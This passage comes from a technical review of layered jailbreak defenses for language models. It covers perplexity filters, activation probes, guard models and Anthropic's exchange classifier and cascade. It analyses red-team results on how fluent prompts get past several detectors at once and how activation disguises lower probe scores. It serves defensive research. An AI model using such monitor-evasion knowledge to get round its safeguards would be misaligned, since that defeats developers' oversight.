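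Both models have about 7 billion parameters and date from 2023. Vicuna was the main target because its safety training is weak. This makes the attack success rates much higher than a developer should expect from a current model, but a model that refuses nearly everything would yield too few successful attacks to show whether two safeguards fail together. Alotaibi and Ahmed don't claim that their results hold for frontier models or for attacks spread over several messages.

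### Same request, same prompt, whole stack

Two safeguards can fail together in more than one sense, and Alotaibi and Ahmed measure three quantities that are easy to confuse:

- **Same-request failure** means that the attacker can get harmful help with a given request past each safeguard, possibly with a different prompt for each.
- **Same-prompt failure** means that one prompt gets past both safeguards.
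- **Stack failure** means that an attack succeeds against the complete system, with all its safeguards running in order.

Suppose that, for one request, prompt P passes the perplexity filter but triggers the probe, and prompt Q does the reverse. This counts as a same-request failure, but neither prompt would get past both detectors. The attacker would need another prompt that passes both, which may be harder to find or may not exist.

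The formula for the joint miss rate applies to a deployed pair of detectors only when both miss rates and the correlation come from the same prompts. Even then, it assumes that both detectors see the prompt unchanged. In a real system, one safeguard may alter the prompt before the next one scores it, so only an attack on the complete system measures its actual miss rate. Alotaibi and Ahmed acknowledge that an earlier version of their work described failures on the same request as failures on the same input.

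### Eight hundred prompts through every safeguard

For the same-prompt test on Vicuna, Alotaibi and Ahmed collected the final 100 prompts from each of eight searches, one against each safeguard and one against the undefended model. They ran all 800 prompts through every safeguard and the undefended model.

| Safeguard | Prompts blocked, out of 800 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 73.5% |
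| Perplexity filter | 0 | 73.5% |
| Early-layer probe | 0 | 73.5% |
| Token-anomaly statistic | 7 | 72.8% |
| Middle-layer probe | 30 | 71.1% |

The perplexity filter blocked nothing, so all 770 prompts that passed the middle-layer probe passed both detectors. About 569 of them also produced a harmful answer. A single fluent prompt can therefore pass both kinds of detector and still draw a harmful answer, and on this model that was the usual outcome.

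The middle-layer probe prevented about 19 successful attacks. About 15 of these used prompts from the search against the perturbation aggregator. The probe made almost no difference to the other 700 prompts.

The attacker barely needed to know about the detectors. Prompts found by searching against the undefended model succeeded 76% of the time with no safeguard, 76% with the perplexity filter and 75% with the middle-layer probe. Excluding the guard model, the choice of safeguard accounted for 67% of the variance in success rates and the choice of search for only 8.5%. Alotaibi and Ahmed explain that four of the seven safeguards left the model's response to almost every prompt unchanged, so the attacker had almost nothing to adapt to. This is a simpler explanation than the one researchers often draw from such results, that attacks transfer from one defence to another.

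This also makes the correlations misleading. Attack success with the perplexity filter in place has a correlation of 1.00 with attack success with the early-layer probe in place. Two detectors that never fire will always get this result, whatever they measure, so it isn't evidence of a shared blind spot. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend running the undefended model on the same prompts, which exposes the problem.

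Multiplying attack success rates causes a different error. The perplexity filter's 73.5% times the middle-layer probe's 71.1% is 52%, but 71.1% of attacks would still succeed against the pair. An attack success rate already includes the model's own refusals, so multiplying two of them counts those refusals twice. The correct calculation multiplies the shares of prompts that pass each detector, here 100% for the filter and 96% for the probe.

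The same-prompt test used one of the three repetitions, so it doesn't measure how much the results would vary between runs. But the probe blocked only 30 of the 800 prompts, so it would have to do far better in another run to change the conclusion. The narrow range of requests is a bigger limitation, because the 800 prompts are eight attempts at each of the same 100 requests.

### How much of the overlap comes from the detectors

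On the same-request measure, attack success against the perplexity filter and against the middle-layer probe correlated at 0.584 on Vicuna. A shared weakness could explain this correlation, but Alotaibi and Ahmed also checked three other possible sources.

The search itself is one source of correlation. When they repeated it against the undefended model, the three pairs of runs had correlations of 0.658, 0.637 and 0.564, averaging 0.620. With no safeguard present, this average measures only how consistently the attack succeeds on the same requests. Among the 15 pairs of safeguards that exclude the guard model, the correlations ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. Five were above 0.620, the highest by only 0.026, which is much smaller than the spread among the three undefended figures. A different kind of adaptive attack, with about a thirtieth of the search budget, gave a similar result. Its undefended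 runs had an average correlation of 0.296, and only one pair of safeguards exceeded that, by 0.030.

Much of this agreement comes from the difficulty of the requests, as in the example with 100 hard attacks and 900 easy ones. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that the average correlation across the 15 pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171 after they adjusted for how often each request succeeded against the undefended model. The correlation between the perplexity filter and the middle-layer probe fell to 0.069. They also fitted a statistical model in which the safeguards shared nothing except the difficulty of each request, and it predicted an average correlation of 0.487. Difficulty accounts for 71% of the association by the first method and 83% by the second.

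I would not lean on either percentage too heavily.

In Yang's data, difficulty explained 32% to 62% of the joint misses beyond the rate expected if the detectors missed independently, depending on how Yang measured difficulty and counted misses.

Grading is the remaining source of noise. A language model judged whether each answer was harmful, and it gave a different verdict on the same text 4.7% of the time, so Alotaibi and Ahmed had it judge every distinct answer five times and took the majority. When they split repeated judgments of the same answers into two sets, the correlation between the sets averaged 0.926. Grading noise is small compared with the randomness of the search.

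One author also labelled 618 answers by hand without seeing the automated graders' labels. Most were cases that had been difficult to grade automatically. The author labelled 494 of them harmful, compared with 402 for the automated graders, so the published success rates may be somewhat too low. When the human labels replaced the automated ones, the undefended correlation fell from 0.620 to 0.594, and none of the 15 pairs had a higher correlation.

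Even with these controls, the correlation is near 0.6 on the same-request measure, so requests that succeed against one safeguard tend to succeed against the other. If the correlation comes mostly from the requests, an operator can't expect to remove it just by replacing one detector with another that works differently.

### Attacking the complete stack

With the guard model included, the stack stopped almost every attack, which left too few successes to compare. So Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked a stack of the other six safeguards and four pairs. For each combination, they compared the measured success rate with a prediction based on the separate searches against each safeguard. The prediction counts a request as a success only if the separate attacks on every safeguard in the combination succeeded.

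| Stack on Vicuna | Measured success | Predicted from members | Strongest member alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six members, no guard model | 57% | 47% | 65% |
| Perplexity filter and token-anomaly statistic | 72% | 65% | 72% |
| Both probes | 75% | 67% | 73% |
| Middle-layer probe and refusal priming | 76% | 67% | 73% |
| Token-anomaly statistic and perturbation aggregator | 66% | 59% | 65% |

The attack on the six-member stack succeeded in 57.3% of attempts, compared with a predicted 47.3% and 74% for the undefended model. In about 172 of 300 attempts, a single prompt passed the perplexity filter, the token-anomaly statistic and both probes, and still drew a harmful answer from a model with two further safeguards. Most of the stack's benefit probably came from the perturbation aggregator, which alone lowered the rate to 65%. None of the four pairs of defenses did better than its stronger member.

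None of the four pairs combined the perplexity filter with the middle-layer probe, so the best evidence on that combination comes from the same-prompt test and the six-member stack, which includes both detectors.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between prediction and measurement to interactions among the safeguards. Chance in the search could explain much of it. Two searches against the undefended model each succeed on about 74% of requests, with a correlation of 0.62, so by the joint formula they both succeed on

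$$0.74^2 + 0.62 \times 0.74 \times 0.26 \approx 0.67$$

The prediction method would give 67% for a "stack" with no safeguards, 7 points below the true rate. The gaps for the four pairs are 7 to 9 points. The gap for the six-member stack is larger, at 10 points, which may be because six searches have more chances than two to fail on a request by bad luck. The method clearly underestimates the risk, but the gap is weak evidence that the safeguards weaken one another.

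An earlier version of the study had the opposite result. The separate searches predicted a 19% success rate for the six-member stack, but the direct attack found no prompt that passed all six. That version set its thresholds on different harmless prompts, and Alotaibi and Ahmed have since corrected a flaw that made supposedly independent searches repeat one another. The reversal is a good reason to be careful with reports that an attack on a stack found nothing, since a better search or a different threshold may find prompts the first attempt missed.

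### A model that refuses more often

On Llama-2-7b-chat, the attack succeeded in 14.7% of attempts against the undefended model and 6.3% against all six safeguards combined. The prediction from the separate searches was 1.3%, again too low. With the refusal-priming prompt alone, the attack succeeded in 5.3% of attempts, so the other five safeguards added no measurable benefit.

The 14.7% success rate on undefended Llama-2 is probably an underestimate. Searches against defended systems ran longer than those against the bare model, and the extra searching made little difference on Vicuna but a large one on Llama-2. In the same-prompt test, prompts from the search against the perturbation aggregator succeeded 42% of the time on undefended Llama-2. The stack may therefore have reduced the risk by more than the 8-point drop from 14.7% to 6.3%.

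With so few successes, the same-request correlations were too unstable to use. The three pairs of undefended runs had correlations of 0.504, 0.237 and 0.171. The result had looked clear after two runs, when no pair of safeguards had a correlation above 0.504, but the third run invalidated it.

The same-prompt test was more informative on Llama-2. The middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts (64%), compared with 30 on Vicuna. But attack success with the probe correlated at 0.965 with attack success without it, because almost all the prompts the probe blocked were ones the model would have refused anyway.

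For example, suppose 100 of the 800 prompts would work on the undefended model. If the probe blocks 514 prompts but only 6 of those 100, the attack success rate falls from 12.5% to 11.75%, and the correlation is 0.965. The true number of working prompts may be different, but because the probe can only block prompts, a correlation of 0.965 means it stopped at most 7% of the successful attacks (1 − 0.965²).

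This is what one would expect if the probe and the model's own refusals tend to fail on the same prompts.

The token-anomaly statistic blocked fewer prompts than the probe, 295 of the 800, but its correlation with the undefended results was only 0.520, so it must have stopped most of the attacks that would have worked. Ranking the two detectors by block rate would have put the probe first.

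## Whether fluent wording limits how far activations can be disguised

We know that a single prompt can pass both detectors, but not whether the perplexity filter makes the activation monitor harder to evade. It could, because the filter rules out gibberish, and some of the prompts that best disguise their activations might be gibberish. To find out, we would have to compare the lowest monitor score that a working jailbreak can reach with and without the fluency requirement.

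### The lowest reachable score

Take one harmful request, one model and one monitor. Let S be the set of prompts, up to some maximum length, that get a harmful answer to the request. Let F be the set of fluent prompts and m(x) the monitor's score for prompt x, with higher scores being more suspicious. The lowest reachable scores without and with the fluency requirement are

$$m^* = \min_{x\in S} m(x), \qquad m^*_F = \min_{x\in S\cap F} m(x)$$

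An unrestricted attacker can use any fluent jailbreak, so the minimum over fluent jailbreaks, m*_F, is at least as large as the minimum over all jailbreaks, m*. If an operator tightens the perplexity limit, m*_F can rise or stay the same but cannot fall, because the change only removes prompts from F.

Requiring fluent wording protects the model only if it raises the lowest score an attacker can reach above the monitor's threshold. If fluency raises that score from 0.1 to 0.4 for a given request and the threshold is 0.5, the attacker still gets through. With a threshold of 0.3, the same increase would stop every jailbreak for that request, but an operator may be unable to set the threshold that low without rejecting too many harmless prompts.

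Each request has its own minimum monitor score, so the benefit of requiring fluency is best expressed as the share of requests it protects. Suppose unrestricted prompts can get below the monitor's threshold for 90 out of 100 requests, and fluent prompts can do so for 70. The fluency requirement then protects 20 of the 100 requests. The average minimum could rise much more than in this example without protecting any requests, if all the increases occurred well below the threshold.

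For one combination of model and probe, any increase in the minimum probe score due to fluency was too small to stop most requests. On Vicuna-7B with a middle-layer probe, fluent prompts got a harmful answer in 73% of Alotaibi and Ahmed's attempts. In each of those cases, the lowest score a fluent prompt could reach must have been below the probe's threshold, though fluency may still have raised it.

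### A tiny fraction of an enormous number

A perplexity filter rules out nearly every possible string. A language model's probabilities for all strings of n tokens add up to 1, and a string with perplexity P has probability P^−n, so at most P^n strings can have a perplexity of P or less.

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^90 strings of 20 tokens. A perplexity limit of 1,000 allows at most 10^60 of them, and a limit of 30 allows at most about 3 × 10^29. The stricter limit excludes all but roughly one string in 10^60 but may still leave far more than anyone could test.

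The size of this cut is a poor guide to how much it raises the minimum score. To see why, suppose, unrealistically, that the monitor's scores for different strings were independent draws from one normal distribution. The lowest of N draws would then be roughly √(2 ln N) standard deviations below the average. That is about 20 standard deviations for 10^90 strings and about 12 for 3 × 10^29, so the attacker could still get more than half as far below the average. Real scores are not independent, and most strings don't get a harmful answer, so we can learn little about any actual monitor from these figures.

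The requirement that the prompt work may also account for much of the limit on how far activations can be disguised. Even a jailbreak that doesn't have to be fluent must convey the request to the model. In the usual gibberish attack, the request stays in plain English and only the suffix can vary.

### When a limited search gives the opposite result

No attacker can test 10^29 prompts. If an attacker draws candidates at random, the expected number of successes is the number drawn times the fraction of prompts in the pool that both work and evade the monitor. Suppose that fraction is 1 in 100,000 among all the strings a search might try and 1 in 500 among fluent prompts.

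| | Unrestricted search | Fluent search |
|---|---|---|
| Density of working, evading prompts | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 500 |
| Expected number among 1,000 candidates | 0.01 | 2 |
| Chance of finding at least one | 1% | 86% |
| Candidates needed for an even chance | about 69,000 | about 350 |

Requiring fluency does not make evasion easier, because an unrestricted attacker can use the same fluent prompts. A tester who gave each search 1,000 candidates might conclude otherwise, since probably only the fluent search would find an evading prompt. The requirement happened to confine that search to a region where evading prompts are more common. An attacker who already knew this would search there anyway, and the filter would make no difference.

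Working jailbreaks may be common among fluent prompts. Pratap and colleagues took their 100 readable jailbreaks from more than 40 public sources, so many people seem to be finding them. But people presumably share the prompts that worked for them, so the collection can't show how common working jailbreaks are among fluent prompts in general. Their audit also had no activation monitor.

Alotaibi and Ahmed's search budgets are more informative about evasion. Their main fluent search evaluated a median of 720 candidates per request. A second attack, which also wrote ordinary language, evaluated only 24. The second attack succeeded in 22% of attempts on undefended Vicuna and 21% with the middle-layer probe. Both searches used feedback to improve their candidates, so these figures don't show how common successful prompts are among fluent ones. Still, the probe seems to have made finding a fluent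 prompt that worked only slightly harder.

The same study includes a case where a restriction appears to help the attacker. On Llama-2-7b-chat, the main attack succeeded in 15% of attempts with no safeguard and 30% with the middle-layer probe. A probe that can only block prompts cannot make a jailbreak work, so the attack probably succeeded more often because the search against the probe ran longer. A comparison of fluent and unrestricted prompts could mislead in the same way if one search runs longer than the other.

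The quality of the search matters as well as its length. In Jain and colleagues' 2023 test, the search method limited the low-perplexity attacks that failed, so their failure is not good evidence about the minimum.

### Block rates for three classes of prompt

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured how often their two probes blocked fluent jailbreaks, requests with a gibberish suffix and plain harmful requests.

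| Probe and model | Fluent | Suffix | Plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer, Vicuna-7B | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.89 |
| Middle layer, Llama-2-7b-chat | 0.49 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Early layer, Vicuna-7B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Early layer, Llama-2-7b-chat | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.44 |

In every row of the table, the probe blocked fluent jailbreaks no more often than gibberish, which is evidence against the idea that fluent wording makes attacks easier to detect. However, the comparison does not isolate fluency, because the search adapted each fluent prompt to the probe and to the individual request, while the gibberish suffix was one fixed string attached to all 100 requests. The difference in block rates could come entirely from that adaptation. To test this, we would need block rates for gibberish adapted to the probe just as thoroughly, which the table does not include.

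The fluent prompts from the search against undefended Vicuna allow a partial check, because that search did not account for any detector. The middle-layer probe stopped roughly one in 76 of the working fluent prompts, compared with one in 11 of the working suffix prompts. The fluent prompts were therefore harder to stop even though they had not been adapted to the probe. But the gap is much smaller than it appears from the block rates and is based on a handful of prompts, and the search had still tailored the fluent prompts to each request.

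Fluency alone evidently doesn't determine a probe's score. The plain requests are ordinary English, and the perplexity filter blocked none of them, but the middle-layer probe blocked 89% of them on Vicuna. Among prompts that all pass the filter, the probe's block rate ranged from 0 to 89%.

The probe's better result on Llama-2, 49%, mostly reflects how often the search failed. In the study's more detailed count, the probe blocked 48 of 100 prompts, all from cases where the search had found no prompt that evaded it. The search did find an evading prompt for each of the other 52 requests, and the probe blocked none of those. The search also came very close to the best possible value of its objective on Vicuna but remained far from it on Llama-2.

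A block rate can't show whether those 48 requests have no fluent prompt that works and evades the probe, or many that a longer search would find. The protection would be real only in the first case, because in the second an attacker would just have to search longer.

### What moves a probe's score

On unmodified prompts, the middle-layer probe had an AUROC of 0.933. The attacked prompts scored an average of 66.4 points lower on the probe's scale than the plain versions of the same requests. All 300 attacked prompts scored below the threshold of −5.2, and the highest score was −10.5. The early-layer probe's scores fell by an average of 24.6.

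These scores are upper bounds on the lowest scores that fluent prompts can reach. The search only required prompts to score below the probe's threshold and did not reward lower scores, so the true minimums may be much lower. However much the fluency requirement raised the scores, even the highest was 5.3 points below the threshold.

It is harder to say how much of the shift comes from disguising harm. Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested whether their probes could tell two collections of harmless prompts apart. A probe that responded only to harm should have had an AUROC near 0.5 on this test.

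| What the probe had to separate | Middle layer (AUROC) | Early layer (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful and harmless requests from one benchmark | 0.933 | 0.643 |
| Two harmless collections | 0.792 | 0.866 |

The early-layer probe was better at identifying a prompt's source than at detecting whether it was harmful, while the middle-layer probe was fairly good at both. This sensitivity to source also affects false alarms. At the threshold where it flagged 26% of the benchmark's harmless prompts, the middle-layer probe flagged 15% of another collection of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse.

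A fluent jailbreak usually surrounds the request with a lot of ordinary prose. That could make it resemble one of the harmless collections and lower its score, even if the model's representation of the harm hasn't changed. Adding the same prose to a harmless question would lower that question's score in the same way. Without that control, we can't tell how much of a 66.4-point drop comes from the change of style and how much from any real disguise.

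Vocabulary is another possible cause. Wang and colleagues tested their probes on harmless questions, such as how to kill a Python process, that contain dangerous-sounding words. The probes flagged between 40% and 80% of these questions. If two classes of attack differ in how many such words they contain, a probe like this would score them differently regardless of fluency.

Appending even irrelevant text can change a probe's performance. David and Fomin appended short passages to users' messages and read the probe at the end of the passage. An instruction to read the message carefully lowered the AUROC on one attack dataset from 0.83 to 0.63 but raised it on two others, so the average barely changed. A remark about the ocean had almost no average effect on Llama-3.1-8B but raised the AUROC by 1.3 points on Gemma. Tests of gibberish suffixes should therefore include a control with harmless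 text of the same length in the same place, since some of the effect may come from appending any text.

### Working jailbreaks with and without a harm signal

A jailbreak may not need to hide the harm. *HARC* (2026) compares two directions in a model's activations, one associated with recognising harm and one with refusing. They diverge in the later layers of Llama-3.1-8B. *HARC* hypothesises that some jailbreaks succeed by suppressing refusal, whether or not the harm signal is still present.

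If that is right, a harm probe would easily catch some of the working prompts for a request and miss others. An attacker who knows nothing about the probe may well produce prompts it catches, while one who knows about it has to find a prompt it misses. That prompt must also be fluent to pass a perplexity filter.

*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) provides some older evidence that readable prompts can disguise activations. In most of the models it examined, successful jailbreaks lowered the activations' alignment with a harmfulness direction. The two jailbreak styles that lowered it most were both readable, so readable text could hide much of the harm signal. However, these styles were not the most successful, so hiding more of the signal did not always mean greater success.

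The drop was largest on Vicuna-13B and much smaller on MPT-7B. Alotaibi and Ahmed mainly studied Vicuna-7B, a smaller model in the same family as Vicuna-13B, so their results may come from a family in which harm is unusually easy to disguise. I wouldn't assume that a fluent prompt could shift the scores as far on a model with stronger safety training.

### Anomaly detectors may gain less from the filter

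A linear probe gives a low score to strings whose activations lie far along one direction. There is no obvious reason why the strings that go furthest in that direction should be readable, so a fluency requirement might well exclude many of the best disguises.

An activation anomaly detector differs from a probe because it gives low scores to prompts whose activations resemble those of trusted prompts, nearly all of which are readable. If gibberish tends to produce unusual activations, the prompts with the lowest anomaly scores are probably fluent already. The filter would then mostly exclude prompts that the detector would flag anyway, and m*_F would be close to m*. A perplexity filter could therefore do more for a probe than for an anomaly detector, which should already be good at catching gibberish.

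This is still a conjecture, and detection rates for the two classes of prompt don't consistently support it. Derya and Sunar's Mahalanobis detector did catch fewer of the two kinds of machine-written readable prompt than of the prompts with gibberish suffixes. They compared it with JBShield, an older detector that uses 30 examples of each kind of attack. JBShield caught 77% and 97% of the two readable kinds and 98% of the gibberish kind, so the gap nearly disappeared for one readable kind. The activations for those prompts must have differed from normal ones in some consistent way that the Mahalanobis detector didn't measure.

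Zhang and colleagues tried three anomaly-detection algorithms on the same sort of data. The table gives their detection scores, for which higher is better.

| Algorithm | Fluent attack | Gibberish suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 0.927 | 0.929 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.900 | 0.856 |
| Principal components | 0.865 | 0.770 |

With the isolation forest they chose for their detector, the two attacks were equally easy to detect. With principal components, the fluent attack was almost 10 points easier to detect. Changing only the algorithm created a gap in the opposite direction from the one the conjecture predicts.

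Both studies used standard attack prompts for these comparisons, so the figures measure how suspicious a typical prompt looks. Even if fluent prompts look more suspicious than gibberish on average, the least suspicious jailbreak might still be a fluent one.

### What disguise costs in answer quality

An attacker wants a useful answer, but a disguise that gets a request past the monitor may also make it harder for the model to answer well. Cunningham and colleagues measured this on Claude Opus 4 with GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Accuracy fell from 74.2% on the undisguised questions to 49% under one disguise and 32.3% under another, only a little above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

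Those disguises targeted classifiers that read text, and neither measurement tested fluency, so we can't tell whether a readable disguise would carry a larger or smaller penalty. The two penalties differed greatly, which suggests that the penalty depends on the particular disguise, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that attackers can probably find disguises with smaller penalties.

Stronger models seem to lose much less accuracy when jailbroken. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied 28 jailbreaks to questions from five science benchmarks. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 at its maximum thinking effort lost 7.7%. On GPQA Diamond, the average accuracy of Opus 4.6 fell only from 92.4% to 87.3%. Models newer than these may lose even less.

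Zhu and colleagues also checked whether unusual text was responsible for the loss of accuracy. The rank correlation between a prompt's perplexity and the loss was −0.25, which was not statistically significant, and it was 0.13 after they accounted for length. The number of tokens a jailbreak added predicted the loss much better, with a correlation of 0.69. These data show no sign that fluent jailbreaks get systematically better or worse answers once length is taken into account, but with only 28 jailbreaks, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of perplexity.

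Some of the longest disguises were unreadable to people but had low perplexity, because each token was easy to predict from the ones before it. A perplexity filter therefore admits some prompts that aren't fluent. An experiment that uses the filter alone to define fluency would include some of these prompts and might underestimate how much having to write ordinary language limits the disguise.

Zhu and colleagues examined 135 variants of the study's strongest attack and found almost no correlation (−0.07) between a text classifier's score and the loss of accuracy. Variants that the classifier scored as less suspicious did not tend to get worse answers. This may not hold for activation monitors, which use the same internal state that the model uses to write its answer.

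Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2026) report in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* that probe recall, the share of attacks caught, could fall from 100% to 0%. They also found that some probe designs held up better than others, and that evading monitors reduced the model's performance on a complex task.

Task difficulty also matters for text disguises. Averaged over the models, Zhu and colleagues' jailbreaks reduced accuracy by 21.8% of its normal level on GPQA Diamond, which requires a lot of reasoning, and by 12.0% on a biology benchmark that mostly tests recall. In a preliminary test in which a version of Opus 4.6 did longer biology tasks as an agent, nine jailbreaks reduced performance by an average of 40%. An attacker who wants one fact may hardly notice the loss, but one who needs a long piece of technical work might find it too large to accept.

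This complicates the comparison of minimums because the result depends on how good an answer must be for the jailbreak to count as successful. The following example uses four invented prompts for the same request, with answer quality measured relative to the answer a model without safeguards gives to an undisguised prompt.

| Prompt | Fluent | Monitor score | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | 0.1 | 30% |
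| B | No | 0.3 | 80% |
| C | Yes | 0.4 | 85% |
| D | Yes | 0.7 | 100% |

If any harmful answer counts, the lowest scores are 0.1 without the fluency requirement and 0.4 with it. If the answer has to reach 80% quality, prompt A no longer qualifies and the scores are 0.3 and 0.4. At 85%, only the fluent prompts remain, so the fluency requirement makes no difference. A study that ignored quality would report that the requirement raises the lowest score by 0.3, but most of that increase comes from prompt A, which produces poor answers. With other numbers, a stricter quality standard could widen the gap instead.

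### A comparison that would isolate fluency

The experiment would run two searches on the same requests, model and monitor, one with the fluency requirement and one without. Both searches would have to adapt to the monitor, start from equally good prompts and evaluate the same number of candidates. The researchers would then compare the lowest monitor scores each search reached at equal answer quality, and the number of requests for which each got below the threshold.

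They should report these results at several levels of effort. The invented figures below show why.

| Candidates per request | Requests evaded, unrestricted search | Requests evaded, fluent search |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 of 100 | 45 of 100 |
| 100,000 | 60 of 100 | 62 of 100 |
| 10,000,000 | 90 of 100 | 65 of 100 |

At 1,000 candidates, fluency seems to help the attacker, because the fluent search starts in a region with more disguises. At 10 million, the fluent search has almost stopped improving, while the unrestricted search keeps finding new disguises. A researcher who tested only 1,000 candidates would draw the wrong conclusion about what fluency rules out, though that result might be more relevant to an attacker with a small budget.

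Comparing the fluent search with the unrestricted one also tests how well the search works. If only the fluent search evades the monitor on a request, the unrestricted search missed a prompt it could have used. The number of such requests roughly indicates how far the search is from finding the true minimum. Requests on which only the unrestricted search succeeds may show a real effect of fluency, but some of them will also be failures of the fluent search. Repeating the searches several times independently would help to tell these apart. Two repetitions are probably too few, since Alotaibi and Ahmed twice had to revise a comparison after a third run.

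The researchers could measure the effect of style by rewording harmless questions in the same ways, with matching lengths and topics. If a fluent framing lowers the probe's score for a harmless question by 60 points, then a drop of 66 points for a harmful one is mostly due to style. The drop would still help the attacker get past that probe, but the developers might be able to remove it by training the probe on more varied text. A drop that appeared only for harmful requests would be more worrying.

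Researchers should run the whole comparison separately for a probe and an anomaly detector, because the fluency requirement could raise the minimum for one but not the other. A monitor that also scores the answer needs its own test, because the perplexity filter restricts only the prompt, and *HARC* raises the possibility that the model still recognises harm while writing its answer, even after a prompt has got past its refusal.

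Alotaibi and Ahmed's study comes closest to this design because it already holds the requests, the model and the probe fixed. It mainly lacks gibberish prompts adapted to the probe with as much effort as the fluent ones, and a measure of how useful the answers are.

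## What other safeguards add, and what they cost

A fluent jailbreak that produces ordinary-looking activations can pass both a perplexity filter and an activation monitor on the prompt, but other safeguards may still catch it. The prompt has to convey a harmful request, which a second language model may recognise. A successful attack also has to produce a harmful answer, which should be harder to disguise than the prompt because the attacker writes the prompt but can influence the answer only through the model.

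### One guard model, two families of attack

The guard model in Alotaibi and Ahmed's seven-member stack has 8 billion parameters and classifies both the prompt and the answer. On Vicuna-7B, it was the only one of the seven safeguards that greatly reduced the success rate of their main attack, from 74% to 3%. It blocked 96% to 98% of fluent, suffix and plain prompts alike on both models in the study.

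Adding the other six safeguards barely improved on the guard model alone. The full stack let through 2.3% of attempts and the guard model 3.0%, a difference of 2 attempts in 300. On Llama-2-7b-chat, the full stack let through none of the 300 attempts and the guard model 1.3%.

Alotaibi and Ahmed then repeated the test with a second family of attacks, in which a language model writes the prompts and revises them after seeing the replies.

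| Safeguard on Vicuna-7B | Attack success, first family | Attack success, second family |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| Perplexity filter | 72% | 24% |
| Middle-layer probe | 73% | 21% |
| Perturbation aggregator | 65% | 19% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | 75% | 7% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% |

The second family had a thirtieth of the search effort and did much worse against everything except the guard model, where its success rate was six times the first family's. Less searching can't explain that higher rate. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute it to the prompts themselves, since the guard model classified the first family's prompts as jailbreak attempts but many of the second family's as harmless requests. The guard model also checked the answers, so it must have passed some harmful ones too.

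With no safeguard, the second family succeeded 22% of the time, so the guard model lowered its success rate by only about 3 percentage points, which could easily be chance. However, the two rates come from separate searches, and the guard model might do better on a fixed set of prompts.

A developer who had tested only the first family would have kept the guard model and dropped the refusal-priming prompt, which was the most effective safeguard against the second. Tests therefore need at least two families that produce prompts in different ways, and developers should plan around each safeguard's weaker result. The full stack's 2.3% was measured on the first family, so it may be far too low for the second.

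### Reading the answer next to the prompt

Anthropic's previous system had one classifier for the prompt and another for the answer. Cunningham and colleagues found that some harmful answers looked harmless unless read with the prompt. They replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, a language model fine-tuned to judge the prompt and the answer together. It scores the prompt first, then rescores the exchange as each batch of new tokens arrives. The software stores its earlier computations, so it doesn't reprocess the whole prompt each time.

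Anthropic paid testers to look for attacks that would get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. They found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the older system and 2 in 226,000 on the exchange classifier, less than half the rate. These numbers are small, though, and at the older system's rate, 226,000 attempts would have turned up only about four. It also took longer to find an attack that answered all eight questions in the required detail. The one found against the exchange classifier took 100 hours, while the four found against the older system took an average of 27 hours.

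The exchange classifier needed about 50% more compute than the two classifiers it replaced, because a larger model now had to process every answer.

### A cheap check before an expensive one

Cunningham and colleagues used a cascade to reduce computation. A small classifier scores every exchange, and a larger one scores only those the small one flags. The small classifier can raise many false alarms because each leads to a second check rather than a refusal, so its developers could set its threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks.

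If running the larger classifier on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, running the small one on all traffic takes about 0.33. The larger one then runs on about 10% of traffic, which adds 0.10 and brings the total to 0.43. The small classifier accounts for 77% of that total. Replacing it with a probe, which uses almost no compute, leaves only the larger classifier's share. The probe in the final system escalates about 5.5% of traffic, so the total falls to about 0.055, an eighth of the compute the two-classifier cascade uses.

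The final system also keeps the probe's score after escalation and averages it with the classifier's:

$$s = 0.55\,s_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,s_{\text{classifier}}$$

An ensemble combines the detectors' scores into one. If the probe gives an exchange a score of 2 and the classifier gives it −3, the combined score is −0.25, so the exchange passes at a threshold of 0. This method takes into account how confident each detector is, whereas refusing whenever either detector raises an alarm would add up their false positives.

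| System | Compute (first system = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 28 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic says the final system adds about 1% to compute. The one serious vulnerability took 30 hours to find, and no attack produced answers to all eight questions that were half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

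The final system clearly saves compute, but it is less certain that it is more robust than the cascade. At the cascade's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 1.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, with a roughly even chance of finding one or none. Anthropic also changed the rewards and half of the questions between the earlier and later rounds of testing. The paid testers found no attack on the cascade that worked on all eight questions, but expert testers outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. The figures for the final system likewise show only what a particular group of testers achieved in a limited time.

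Like the entropy gate in front of Llama Guard, a cascade can't catch an attack that its first stage passes. It helps because the first threshold is low. To avoid escalation in Anthropic's system, an exchange has to score below the top 5.5% of ordinary traffic on the probe. If the probe were used alone and could refuse only 0.05% of traffic, an attack could score much higher and still get through.

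### Why the probe and the classifier err differently

The ensemble works because its two detectors tend to rank attacks differently. When Cunningham and colleagues compared how detectors ranked exchanges from recorded jailbreak attempts, the probe's rankings correlated less with the Haiku 4.5 classifier's than the smaller classifier's did. Averaging the probe with the Haiku 4.5 classifier lowered attack success substantially, whereas averaging the two classifiers brought only a modest gain.

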